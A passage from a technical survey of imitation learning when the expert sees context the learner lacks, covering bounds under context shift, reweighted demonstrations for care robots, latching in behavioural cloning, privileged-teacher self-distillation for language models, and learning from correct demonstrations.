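The three-state example with opposite rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose context x₁, in which B gives the reward, has probability 0.7 in the data and 0.3 in use. The expert went to B in 70 per cent of the recorded episodes. In use, the expert's policy would go there in only 30 per cent of episodes, but the opposite policy would go there in 70 per cent. The opposite policy is therefore the only deterministic policy that matches the data, and it gets no reward. The expert's value is γ under both mixes, so the added term in the corrected bound is zero and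 the ε terms account for the entire loss.

Reversing the features of the simulated users probably had a similar effect. An uneven mix of contexts may also explain why imitation worked so well at β = 0, because it prevents the opposite policy from matching, as in the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Equally common contexts might have given a worse result even without shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues chose the Beta distributions to create severe shifts, and they caution that real users need not resemble these distributions.

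### Adding a reward

Theorem 2 shows that when the old mix is unknown and the reward can be anything, no method can use such data to rule out a catastrophic policy. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that receives a reward as it practises. It could ignore the recordings and use ordinary reinforcement learning, but the recordings may greatly reduce the trial and error it needs.

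The obvious way to use the expert's demonstrations is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for departing from the expert's occupancy measure, but this penalty is biased under context shift. In the counterexample, the policy that leaves a third of the washable patients unwashed incurs no penalty, while the expert's own policy does. If the penalty has enough weight, the learner will choose the worse policy.

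Corrective trajectory sampling removes the bias by letting the learner change the weights of the recordings. The learner maximises

v_ρo(π) − λ · min over ρ_s of D( d_ρo , d*_ρs ),

where D is a measure of mismatch, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and d*_ρs is the expert's occupancy measure under a hypothetical mix ρ_s. The expert's policy then pays nothing, because ρ_s can equal ρ_o.

Weights on whole recordings can take the place of the missing contexts in this computation. A context lasts for an entire episode, so changing the mix only changes how often each kind of episode occurs. Suppose the carer's data contain 50 light sessions and 50 firm ones. Giving each light session a weight of 0.016 and each firm one 0.004 produces the occupancy measure that the carer would have on the ward with 80 per cent light-touch patients. Weighting single steps would work less well because it could produce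 mixtures that no group of patients would, such as many wipes with hardly any reaching for an arm. Proposition 2 of the paper establishes that suitable weights exist in the limit of unlimited recordings, if every context that occurs in use also occurred when the data were collected.

In practice the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its states and actions.
2. Try many sets of weights on the expert's recordings. For each set, train a network g to tell the weighted recordings from the learner's behaviour, and keep the set with the smallest mismatch.
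3. Subtract λ · g(s, a) from the reward and improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The weights come from whichever mix best fits the learner's current behaviour, which may not be the true mix. A robot that gives every patient on the new ward the wrong touch uses a light touch in 20 per cent of its sessions. Weights of 0.004 on each light session and 0.016 on each firm one fit this behaviour perfectly, so the robot receives no penalty. Reweighting therefore makes the recordings less informative about which patient should get which touch, and the robot has to learn this from the reward. The robot is still penalised for behaviour that the expert never showed with any patient, such as waving the sponge in the air.

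Theorem 4 covers a version of this algorithm that estimates the occupancy measures directly. It assumes that the reinforcement learning step in round k comes within 1/√k of the best policy for the adjusted reward. Under this assumption, the algorithm comes within η of the best achievable objective after on the order of 1/η⁴ samples. Halving η therefore takes about sixteen times as many samples.

With enough recordings of an optimal expert, this is also a guarantee about the reward. The expert's policy has the highest possible value in use and no penalty, so the best objective equals v_ρo(π*). A penalty can only lower the objective, so any policy whose objective is within η of the best has a value of at least v_ρo(π*) − η. With few recordings, or with contexts in use that never occurred when the data was recorded, the expert's policy may also be penalized, and the learner may then choose a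 policy that earns less reward.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the recordings speed up learning, and Tennenholtz and colleagues leave that question open. A reinforcement learning algorithm good enough to satisfy the assumption would find an optimal policy from the reward alone. The evidence for using the recordings therefore comes from experiments with a more practical version of the algorithm that uses neural networks.

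### The care-robot tasks

Tennenholtz and colleagues ran those experiments on four tasks in Assistive Gym: feeding, giving a drink, dressing and bathing. The context consisted of the patient's sex, mass, radius, height, impairment and preferences. The learner worked with the simulator's usual patients. In the expert's data, each patient came from a shifted distribution with probability β and from the usual one otherwise. One of the shifted distributions differed from the usual patients as follows:

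| Feature | Usual patients | Shifted patients |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 30% | 80% |
| Average mass of men | 78.4 kg | 88.4 kg |
| Tremor | 20% | 70% |
| Limited movement | 40% | 10% |
| Weakness | 30% | 10% |
| No impairment | 10% | 10% |
| Weight of the penalty for hitting the patient with food | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 2.1 |

The experiments used a β of 0.3 for a small shift and 0.8 for a large one. With these shifted patients, 35 per cent of the patients in the data have a tremor at β = 0.3 and 60 per cent at β = 0.8. Even the smaller shift would be too large for Theorem 5. If impairment were the whole context, the odds of a tremor would differ by a factor of about 2.15 between the data and use, so Γ would already exceed 2. Reweighting is less restricted because the data always include recordings of the usual patients, which make up about 70 per cent of the recordings at β = 0.3 and 20 per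 cent at β = 0.8.

The expert had trained on a detailed reward that included the distance to the goal, such as from the spoon to the mouth. The learner's reward left out this distance, so the learner had to discover more by trial and error. The experiments compared three learners: one used only the reward, one also used the recordings as they were, and one reweighted them. Each result was an average over five runs.

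On all four tasks, both learners with recordings ended with better policies than the learner with reward alone. The strength of the shift mattered a lot in feeding, drinking and dressing, where the patient's size and movements determine where the spoon, cup or sleeve has to go. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that correcting for the shift can improve performance significantly. In the recommender simulation, they found that data with a strong shift also helped a learner that received a reward, although pure imitation of the same kind of data had led to a catastrophic policy.

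These results do not test the bound on matching policies, since a learner that receives a reward can discover and correct a bad match. They also provide little evidence about patients with opposite wishes, because no simulated patient wants to be hit with food. The shifted distribution above changes how heavily patients penalise being hit, and the most sensitive penalise it about five times as heavily as the least sensitive.

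## 2022 to 2026: learners that never see the context

The 2021 theorems concern a learner that sees the context when it acts, but a robot on an ordinary ward may have to act without seeing it. The 2ε bound still holds if the robot matches the carer, because the proof only requires their averaged occupancy measures to be equal. But a learner that cannot see the context may be unable to match the expert, and even when it can, another policy may get more reward.

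### Matching can be worse than ignoring the minority

Consider one state and two actions. In 60 per cent of contexts action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns nothing, and in the other 40 per cent the rewards are swapped. The expert sees the context and always earns 1. A context-blind learner that copies the 60/40 split takes action 1 in 60 per cent of episodes whatever the context, so on average it earns

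0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A learner that always takes action 1 earns an expected reward of 0.6. Its behaviour does not match the expert's, but no context-blind policy does better, because action 2 has an expected reward of only 0.4.

If a share m of contexts is in the minority, a learner that copies the expert's split between actions loses 2m(1 − m), while one that always takes the majority's action loses m. With a minority of 1 per cent, the losses are 0.0198 and 0.01. The theorem's 2ε bound, with the majority's reward as r₀, is 0.02, so the first learner's loss is close to the maximum.

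However, the learner cannot tell from the recordings whether it should always take the majority's action. Suppose the 60 per cent would still earn 0.9 from the wrong action, while the 40 per cent would earn nothing. Always taking action 1 then loses 0.4, always taking action 2 loses 0.06, and copying the split loses 0.264. The recordings are the same as before because the expert still behaves the same way.

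### When no context-blind policy matches

In these examples the context affects only the reward, so the states and actions form a single Markov decision process. Some policy in that process reproduces the expert's occupancy measure averaged over contexts, so a learner that never sees the context can always match that average. If the context also changes the dynamics, the learner may be unable to reach the states that the expert reaches.

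*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classic puzzle. One of two doors hides gold and the other hides a tiger, and the gold is equally likely to be behind either door. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, and finding the tiger gives −100. The agent can listen at the doors first, which gives a reward of −1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it opens the right door without listening.

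The reward for finding gold is the same in both contexts, so the context-free reward error is zero. A policy that matched the expert would lose nothing, but a learner that cannot see the context cannot match the expert because it does not know which door to open. If it opens each door half the time, as the expert does across contexts, its discounted total reward is −45γ. If it listens first, the total is γ(10γ − 1). (Vuorio and colleagues give 10γ − 1, which leaves out one step of discounting.) With γ at 0.9, the copying learner gets −40.5, the listening learner 7.2 and the expert 9.

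Choosing the policy with the smallest mismatch does not help. The total variation distance from the expert's occupancy measure is 0.045 for the learner that opens a door at random and 0.19 for the one that listens. The guessing learner is closer because it differs from the expert only in what turns out to be behind the door, while the other learner listens, which the expert never does. Even the smaller distance allows a large loss, because the rewards span 110 points and the raw sum of rewards is ten times the scaled value. The imperfect-matching bound is therefore 0.045 × 110 × 10 = 49.5, which is exactly what the guessing learner loses.

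### Working out the context from history

A learner that cannot see the context can still use its history h_t, the states and actions so far in the episode. Swamy and colleagues study cases where this history gradually reveals the context.

Behavioural cloning seems well suited to this. A programmer could train a network on the recordings to predict the expert's next action from everything that came before. With enough data, the network behaves as if it held a belief about the context,

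p_clone(x | h_t) ∝ ρ(x) Π_i π_E(a_i | s_i, x) P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, x),

and averaged the expert's action probabilities over that belief. (The product runs over the steps so far, and the first state is assumed not to depend on the context.) On the recordings this is correct. The expert knew the context, so each of its actions is evidence about it.

When the learner acts for itself, the earlier actions are its own. It chose them without knowing the context, so they are not evidence, and the correct belief leaves them out:

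p_own(x | h_t) ∝ ρ(x) Π_i P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, x).

The cloned policy keeps using the first formula. It treats its own first guess as the choice of a well-informed expert, repeats it, and then treats the repetition as further evidence. Swamy and colleagues call this latching and cite reports of self-driving systems that kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

A bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between several levers or "arms", makes the error easy to calculate. In the version in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, one of five arms is right for the whole episode. The expert pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Pulling the right arm gives a positive signal with probability 3/4, and pulling a wrong one does so with probability 1/4. Suppose the learner tries arm 1 at random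 and gets a negative signal:

| | Belief that arm 1 is right | Chance of pulling it next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 20% | 20% |
| Afterwards, cloned policy | 33% | 27% |
| Afterwards, correct belief | 8% | 14% |

The cloned policy becomes more confident in arm 1 after pulling it and getting a negative signal. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 1 against any other arm by 6, because the expert would pull arm 1 with probability 0.6 if it were the right arm and 0.1 if it were not. The negative signal divides those odds by only 3, so they double overall. If the signals were 95 per cent reliable, a negative one would divide the odds by 19, and the cloned policy would soon give up on a bad arm.

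Whether cloning works therefore depends on whether the signals or the expert's actions provide stronger evidence. Swamy and colleagues tested this on a five-arm bandit by varying how often the expert made mistakes and how often the signal was wrong, running each learner for 2,000 steps and averaging over 100 trials. The learner with the correct belief did as well as the expert at every setting where the signal carried any information. The learner with the cloned belief also matched the expert at some settings, but at others it repeated its first arm indefinitely and was right a fifth of the time. The boundary between these outcomes was sharp, so a small change in either error rate could decide whether cloning worked. Cloning worked over a wider range of signal error rates when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's actions were then weaker evidence.

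Both learners in this experiment used exact formulas with the true probabilities, so more recordings would not have stopped the latching. Training on the learner's own behaviour does help. DAgger (dataset aggregation) runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done at each point, and adds the answers to the training data. Adversarial imitation also trains on the learner's own behaviour, but does not need the expert to answer questions.

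### What the learner can achieve in the long run

Swamy and colleagues measure success by the average imitation gap, the expert's mean reward per step minus the learner's over an episode of T steps. Their theorem bounds this gap as T grows:

- For a learner that queries the expert, the gap is at most H times the matching error that remains late in the episode.
- For a learner that matches rewards by acting in the environment, the gap is at most the remaining error.
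- For a cloned policy, the gap is at most the sum of its errors over the whole episode.

The constant H measures recoverability. It is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. Pulling a wrong arm in the bandit loses one step's reward, but falling off a cliff can lose the reward for the rest of the episode.

The first two bounds go to zero if two conditions hold. One is identifiability, which here means that over a single long episode, some function of the history approaches the true context-dependent reward, or the expert's long-term value for an action, regardless of which policy is acting. The other is that the learner can represent a policy whose matching error goes to zero over time. The bandit meets both conditions if the learner keeps trying every arm occasionally. The tiger problem does not, because a learner that opens the wrong door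 cannot try again.

The cloning bound is weaker because small errors can add up. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a learner that steps off a cliff at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error shrinks towards zero, but its chance of surviving T steps is 1/(T + 1), so it almost certainly falls eventually and earns nothing afterwards. The learner fails because it cannot undo its mistakes, even though the example has no hidden context.

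A finite number of early mistakes also has no effect on a long-run average, but it does reduce the discounted value. With γ at 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65 per cent of the weight, so a robot that needs ten steps to work out what a patient wants could have an average gap of zero and still lose most of the discounted value.

In two simulated running tasks, the results mostly fitted the theory. In one, a cheetah-like robot had to run at a target speed that the expert knew, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In the other, an ant-like robot's target speed was hidden from the learner for the first 200 steps. Swamy and colleagues gave the learners 25 recordings and, in some versions, the last five steps of history. Over four runs per method, history made behavioural cloning worse. It did not seriously harm DAgger, and with enough time it helped DAgger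 predict the expert's actions.

### A context that affects only the reward leaves no trace

The cheetah's target speed changes the reward but not its body, so without an added signal the robot's experience would have been the same whatever the target. The learner could identify the target only because Swamy and colleagues added a signal indicating whether the robot was moving too fast or too slow.

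This follows from the formula for p_own. If the dynamics do not depend on x, the factors P(s′ | s, a, x) are the same for every context and cancel out, so the learner's belief stays at ρ(x) for the whole episode. In the 60/40 example, the learner would keep drawing from the same 60/40 split and earn 0.52 per step, however long it acted. Likewise, the washing robot's belief would not change with patients who show no reaction to its touch.

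Latching does no extra harm in this case because the policy gets no evidence about the context during the episode. A cloned policy in the 60/40 example draws its first action at random and repeats it for the rest of the episode, and it also earns 0.52 on average.

When the context does leave a trace, the learner does not need to know what the trace means. If the recorded carer changes to a light touch whenever a patient pulls back, the recordings link the movement to the response, so the robot can copy it without a reward or a label for the patient's type. The movement is more useful here than a type entered on a tablet, which may not appear in the recordings.

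### Acting on a belief

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions during training, and carers may not have time for that. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* proposes a method that works with stored recordings and practice in the environment:

1. Let the learner act, and train one network to guess the context from its trajectory and another to predict the next state from that guess. The learner's actions do not depend on the true context, so the first network learns to rely on the dynamics.
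2. Use the first network to infer a context for each of the expert's recordings.
3. Train a policy to copy the expert given the inferred context.
4. In use, update the guess after every step and act on it.

In the bandit, with 100 steps per episode and ten runs, a network trained by ordinary cloning closely reproduced the mistaken belief, while the new method closely reproduced the correct one. The next tests used a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a cheetah with a hidden target speed and an ant with a hidden goal. The new method matched DAgger on two of these tasks and came close on the third. Generative adversarial imitation learning should outperform cloning according to Swamy and colleagues' theorem, but it did worse on the cheetah and ant tasks. The theorem assumes that training succeeds, and adversarial training is often unstable.

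This method assumes nothing about the reward. The learner chooses among the actions the expert would take in each context, weighting them by how likely it considers that context. But it never takes a step just to gather information, because the expert had no need to. In the tiger problem, it would open a door at random.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* handles the tiger problem by first estimating which rewards would explain the expert's choices. The expert never listens in the recordings, so the method cannot infer the penalty for listening from them, and the designers have to supply a probability distribution for it. The method then computes the best policy for a learner that is uncertain about the context. Under that policy, the learner listens if the information is worth the penalty. Vuorio and colleagues compare this to a fruit-picking robot with no sense of touch. A human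 picker feels whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot should turn the fruit and look at it from all sides, which no human demonstrated.

In return, the method makes two strong assumptions about the reward: it is a weighted sum of known features, as in the 2004 work, and it is the same in every context. The second assumption fails when patients want different touches, unless the designers redefine the state. If a sensor could detect whether a patient is comfortable, the designers could add comfort to the state and reward it equally for everyone. Patients would then differ in their dynamics, meaning which touch makes them comfortable, and the robot could learn this by trial and error. But a sensor that detects comfort reliably is difficult to build.

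### A bound for contexts that change and noisy demonstrations

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lets the context change during an episode and adds noise that neither the expert nor the learner observes. In its example, airline staff set ticket prices using what they know about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data. Operating costs that the staff do not yet know also shift the final prices. A learner that tries to infer demand from past prices may mistake the effects of cost changes for the staff's decisions.

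To separate the two, Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is simply added to the expert's action and that noise more than k steps old has no connection with the present. Their algorithm learns to simulate the last k steps from the older history, then fits a policy to the simulated histories. For a deterministic expert, the loss in total undiscounted reward over T steps is at most

T² (c e ν + 2δ).

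Here e is the error that remains after training. The factor ν measures how much larger the policy's error can be than the error that training detects, and it never falls as k increases. The constant c measures how much a small change in the action matters once the noise is added. The last term, δ, bounds the distance between the expert's private information and what the history reveals about it.

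Several earlier settings are special cases:

| Situation | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| The expert has no private information, or the history reveals all of it | T² c e ν |
| The expert has private information but there is no noise | T² (2e/√n + 2δ), for actions with n dimensions |
| Neither private information nor noise | T² e |

The δ term makes the bound very loose for a fixed preference that the learner's observations never reveal. If two preferences are equally common, the learner's belief stays at one half and δ is ½, so the bound is at least T². With rewards between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than T, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 1/(2T), or 0.005 for an episode of 100 steps.

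The value of δ depends on how much the learner can find out about the context, while ε depends on how much the context affects the reward. The 2ε bound can therefore be useful even for a robot that never learns its patients' preferences, if the patients hardly care which touch they get.

### Language models that copy a teacher who sees the answer

In 2026, researchers met the same difficulty in training language models to solve mathematical and other reasoning problems. In on-policy self-distillation, the student and teacher are copies of the same model. The student sees a problem and writes a solution. The teacher also sees a reference solution, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

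The student cannot see the reference solution r, so it cannot copy everything the teacher does. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, split the training loss into two parts:

average over r of D(teacher given r, student) = D(average teacher, student) + I(token; r).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's next token depends on r. Training can reduce only the first part, so the best student reproduces the average teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result.

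In the 60/40 example, this loss is smallest, at 0.67, for the learner that copies the split. The learner that always takes action 1 earns more reward, but its loss is infinite because it gives no probability to an action the expert sometimes takes.

The teacher's advantage can be large. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* tested the student and the teacher on unfinished solutions in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model had gone wrong. The student reached a correct answer from 37 per cent of them and the teacher from 77 per cent. The teacher's rate was 61 per cent when it saw only the final answer, and no better than the student's when it saw an unrelated reference.

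Yang and colleagues found that when a student copied such a teacher, its accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, the student also referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that it did not have. They attribute this to individual training updates, each of which pulls the student towards one particular solution. These pulls cancel on average, but individual updates can still teach the student to associate problems with their solutions. In their remedy, a reward for correct final answers determines whether each token in an attempt should become more or less likely, and the teacher influences only the size of the change.

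Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, instead gives one teacher the first half of the solution and adds a scaled-down version of what a second teacher learns from the rest. Both studies report average scores over several benchmarks, though not the same ones:

| Study | Before training | Copying the fully informed teacher | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 51.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
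| Zhang | 58.2 | 67.9 | 70.3 |

Copying the informed teacher therefore gained 1 point in one study and almost 10 in the other. At the end of training, Zhang counted 23 cases where the copying student took an unsupported shortcut and 18 where the alternative did. The advantage Zhang reports may be slightly overstated, because the two mathematics scores in the average equal the best results from two different settings of the scale.

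Other evidence on leaks and on the value of the hidden information is mixed. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), mentions of the hidden information became more common in the training texts, but not meaningfully more common in what the student wrote when working alone. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, describes results in which hidden information lowered scores by up to 17 per cent for models that reason at length but helped models tuned to follow instructions. According to *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a teacher that saw the solution to an unrelated problem trained better students, on average over five models, than one that saw the correct answer. Some of the benefit of copying must therefore come from something other than the hidden information.

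In all these experiments, the hidden information is about the solution. It does not affect the reward, because the problem, which the student sees, determines whether an answer is correct. A better student could work out the solution for itself, whereas the washing robot could not work out by reasoning which touch a silent patient prefers. These results are therefore evidence about the difficulty of matching, not about hidden rewards.

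### Robot teachers trained to be copyable

Engineers often train robots in a similar way. A teacher with full information about a simulation learns the task first, and a student with only a camera or other limited sensors then copies the teacher. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) change the teacher instead of the student. They train two networks to translate the teacher's and the student's observations into a common code that keeps only what both can see. The teacher learns the task from this code, so it cannot depend on information the student lacks.

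They compared this with students that copied an ordinary, fully informed teacher, and with a student trained directly on the reward. In three of the tasks, the students succeeded this often:

| Task | Behavioural cloning | DAgger | RAIL | Trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 98% | 78% |

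The ordinary teachers succeeded every time. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teachers, all the copying methods came close to the teachers' performance, so the missing information seems to explain the failures.

In TunnelVision, the goal never moves and the hidden information is the position of nearby obstacles. The student sees only the three squares in front of it. The ordinary teacher sees all around itself, so it has no reason to turn before it moves. The RAIL teacher has to learn to turn and look, and the student can copy that.

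Corners does have a hidden reward. The agent starts in the middle of a 9 by 9 grid, and one of the four corners is the target. The ordinary teacher sees which one, but the RAIL teacher and the student do not. A separate network used to predict the target from the RAIL teacher's code was right 25.4 per cent of the time, about chance. The student still reached the target in every episode, because 60 steps are enough to visit every corner.

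Success rates don't measure how long the search takes. An agent that knows the target needs 4 moves, while one that tours the corners needs 16 on average. If each move reduces the reward by 0.01, not knowing the target lowers the average reward by 0.12, even though the gap between RAIL's teacher and its student is zero.

Visiting each corner in turn works in Corners because a wrong corner only wastes time and the episode ends at the right one. A robot that tried both touches on every patient would use the wrong touch on each of them some of the time, and it would not know when to stop. RAIL also needs a reward to train the teacher, and the washing example has no reward. The closest equivalent on the ward would be to record a carer who has never met the patients. That carer would probably start by asking each patient what they prefer, and a robot could copy the question.

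## 2024 to 2026: aiming at something other than the expert's average behaviour

If patients disagree strongly, the 2ε bound can exceed the carer's whole value, in which case matching the carer guarantees nothing. A learner can instead aim, for example, for the best result under the worst reward that fits the recordings, or for an answer that is acceptable under all of several possible rules. These aims require information that plain matching doesn't need.

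### Planning for the worst reward that fits the recordings

In May 2024, *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, applied partial identification to a learner that cannot observe the context. Partial identification means working out the range of values a quantity can take when the data do not determine it. Here the quantity is the reward the learner would earn for an action. This can differ from what the expert earned for the same action, because the expert took it when it suited the context. On the washing ward, a light wipe always earned the carer 1, since only patients who like a light touch got one. A robot that cannot tell the patients apart would earn 0.7 on average for a light wipe.

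Let p(a | s) be the share of the expert's visits to state s in which it takes action a, and r̃(s, a) the average reward it earns by doing so. If a context-blind learner takes a in state s, the expert would have done the same in a share p(a | s) of cases, and there the learner also earns r̃(s, a) on average. In the other cases the recordings show nothing about a, so its reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The learner's expected reward R(s, a) therefore satisfies

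p(a | s) r̃(s, a) ≤ R(s, a) ≤ p(a | s) r̃(s, a) + 1 − p(a | s).

The range for a light wipe is 0.5 to 1, and the true figure is 0.7. The range for a firm wipe is 0.4 to 0.9, and the true figure is 0.5.

If every reward is at its lower limit, no context-blind learner can match the expert. The carer earns 0.5 from the light half of the wipes and 0.4 from the firm half, for a total of 0.9. The robot has to choose between an action worth 0.5 and one worth 0.4, so it earns at most 0.5. Ruan and colleagues prove that the learner can also fall short over many steps if the hidden variable affects both the reward and the next state. If every combination of state, action and reward has some probability in the recordings, there is an environment that fits them where every context-blind policy earns less than the expert. They also sampled 1,000 random two-state environments, and the learner fell short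 in all of them.

A guarantee becomes possible if the hidden variable affects only the reward. The learner can then work out from the recordings how each action changes the state, and choose which states to visit. Write d_E(s) and d(s) for the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit s. In the worst case the learner falls short of the expert by

ν = max over r̃ of Σ_{s,a} p(a | s) r̃(s, a) [ d_E(s) − π(a | s) d(s) ],

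where the maximum covers every r̃ that the designers consider possible. A policy for which ν is zero or less does at least as well as the expert, however strongly the rewards depend on context.

One of Ruan and colleagues' test environments shows how a learner can do better than the expert. The expert moves between two states, and only state 0 gives a meaningful reward. The expert takes action 1 in 62 per cent of its visits to state 0, and its reward when it does so averages 0.81. A learner that always takes action 1 there therefore averages at least 0.62 × 0.81 = 0.50. The expert's own average in state 0 is also 0.50, because its other action earns almost nothing. In state 1, action 0 leads back to state 0 with probability 0.68 and action 1 with probability 0.51, but the expert takes action 1 more than half the time. A learner that always takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1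 returns to state 0 sooner, and in the long run it earns at least 0.284 per step, compared with the expert's 0.264.

This expert was wasting time in state 1. No learner can beat an expert that sees the context and acts optimally, so the theorem can at best guarantee that the learner matches such an expert. The designers also have to know something about the rewards. Suppose the possible rewards include one that gives the same amount c everywhere. The expert then receives c, but the learner is guaranteed c only when it takes the action the expert would have taken. Its guaranteed reward is therefore lower than the expert's unless the expert always takes the same action in each state the learner visits.

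If the designers know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the calculation still supports a useful rule for a single decision, which is to always take the expert's most common action. The loss is then at most the share of cases in which the expert did something else. Unlike ε, this share can be measured from the recordings. When a small minority has a strong preference, this bound is half of 2ε. But if half the patients slightly prefer a firm touch and ε is 0.005, the bound is 0.5, while 2ε is 0.01.

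Ruan and colleagues turn the calculation into an algorithm by changing one step of generative adversarial imitation learning. They multiply the discriminator's signal for each of the learner's actions by p(a | s), so the learner tries to bring the weighted occupancy measure p(a | s) d(s, a) close to the expert's d_E(s, a). This favours actions that the expert takes often in the same state, but less strongly in practice than in theory. In the 60/40 example from the previous section, the practical version's objective is smallest when the learner takes the majority's action about 66 per cent of the time. That earns 0.53, compared with 0.52 for copying the split and 0.6 for always taking the majority's action.

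In a driving simulation where the expert knew about slippery roads and the learner did not, the weighted method got more reward than both behavioural cloning and the unweighted adversarial method. It also did best in the two-state environment. For hidden variables that affect the next state but not the reward, Ruan and colleagues put bounds on the transition probabilities in a similar way, and this version did best on intensive care records.

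Their hidden variable takes a new value at every step, whereas a patient's preference lasts for the whole session. This makes no difference on the washing ward, because the robot meets the same patients in the same state whatever it does. In a longer task, the carer's earlier choices might determine which patients end up in which state. The average reward for an action in a given state would depend on who had acted before, so the bounds would not hold as they stand.

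*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* relies on different knowledge, a causal diagram of the task. Its algorithm stops if the diagram fails the test for imitability, as the ward's diagram would. The method can remove a misleading sensor, such as the compass that the wind disturbs, but it cannot supply a missing preference. One result is still relevant to the ward, because it shows that good scores during training can hide a problem. Learners that used the compass scored about as well as those that ignored it while the wind had the same distribution as in the recordings, and they failed only when the wind changed.

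### Any correct answer will do

An expert's actions can also vary because several of them are equally good. A mathematics question may have millions of valid written solutions, and a learner needs only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, therefore give up matching as a goal. Their learner sees a series of questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, and must then answer new questions correctly almost as often as the demonstrator does. (They call the question a context, but the learner sees it, so here it counts as part of the state.)

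Matching the demonstrator's behaviour can be impossible even when answering correctly is trivial. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, the learner cannot make a mistake, but no number of demonstrations would show it which answers the demonstrator prefers on questions that have not come up.

Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a known, finite list of candidate rules, each specifying which answers are correct for each question. They put no restriction on the demonstrator. Under this assumption, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, the usual way of training language models on examples, can fail. Suppose there are two possible answers and two rules, a strict one that accepts only answer 0 and a lenient one that accepts both. If the strict rule is true, every demonstration is a 0. The lenient rule fits these demonstrations too, so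 a learner that maximises likelihood may adopt it and answer 1 to every new question, although 0 is correct under both rules.

Making the learner choose uniformly at random among the answers a rule accepts does not solve the problem. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers and a false rule accepts 100, with only one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives that one. Its probability is 1/100 under the false rule and 1/101 under the true rule, so the false rule fits the demonstrations better. The learner therefore chooses the false rule and is right 1 per cent of the time.

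Their own algorithm gives every rule a weight of 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Read the question and give the answer with the largest total weight of rules behind it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of rules, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were correct. The total weight of the rules never grows, because the learner picks the answer supported by the most weight, so step 3 adds no more than step 2 removes. The true rule always accepts the demonstrator's answer, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|. With a million rules, the learner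 makes at most 19 mistakes. A simple majority vote among the rules that are still consistent, without the doubling, can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

To answer new questions after m demonstrations, the learner picks one of the m stages of this process at random and uses the weights from that stage. If the demonstrations are all correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

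(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

With a million candidate rules, about 5,300 demonstrations keep the loss below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, gentler weight changes still work, but the loss may shrink only as 1/√m. Neither bound depends on the number of possible answers, whereas the error in estimating an occupancy measure grows with the number of state-action pairs. The method closely resembles Syed and Schapire's game, with one feature for each candidate rule. In the conference version of *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2026), Joshi and colleagues note that a direct implementation needs time and memory proportional to |R|, which is exponential in the number of parameters when a neural network represents the rules.

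### When the right answer depends on who is asking

Suppose people ask what dose of a medicine to take. The full dose is right for 60 per cent of them, and half the dose is right for the other 40 per cent, who have a kidney problem. The demonstrator knows who has the problem and always answers correctly, but the data contain only the questions and answers.

A rule based on the question and answer alone can fit these data only if it accepts both doses. If the list contains such a rule, the learner will treat both doses as right for everybody and may give either. If it does not, every rule's weight falls to zero and the learner has no basis for choosing a dose. Both cases violate the assumption that the true reward is on the list, because the true reward depends on the person.

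The gentler version of the algorithm does better. Averaged over people, the full dose earns 0.6 and half the dose earns 0.4. If this average reward is on the list, the theorem applies to it, with the demonstrator's answers treated as those of someone who gives out doses in the same proportions without looking at the patient. That person would earn 0.52, so the learner is guaranteed nearly 0.52, compared with the demonstrator's 1.

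Giving doses in the demonstrated proportions is a matching policy, so it loses at most 2ε. The learner's total loss is then at most 2ε plus the statistical error. A short list of rules reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but not the loss from the missing fact. Writing rules about the kidney problem would not help either, because nobody could check them against data that do not include it.

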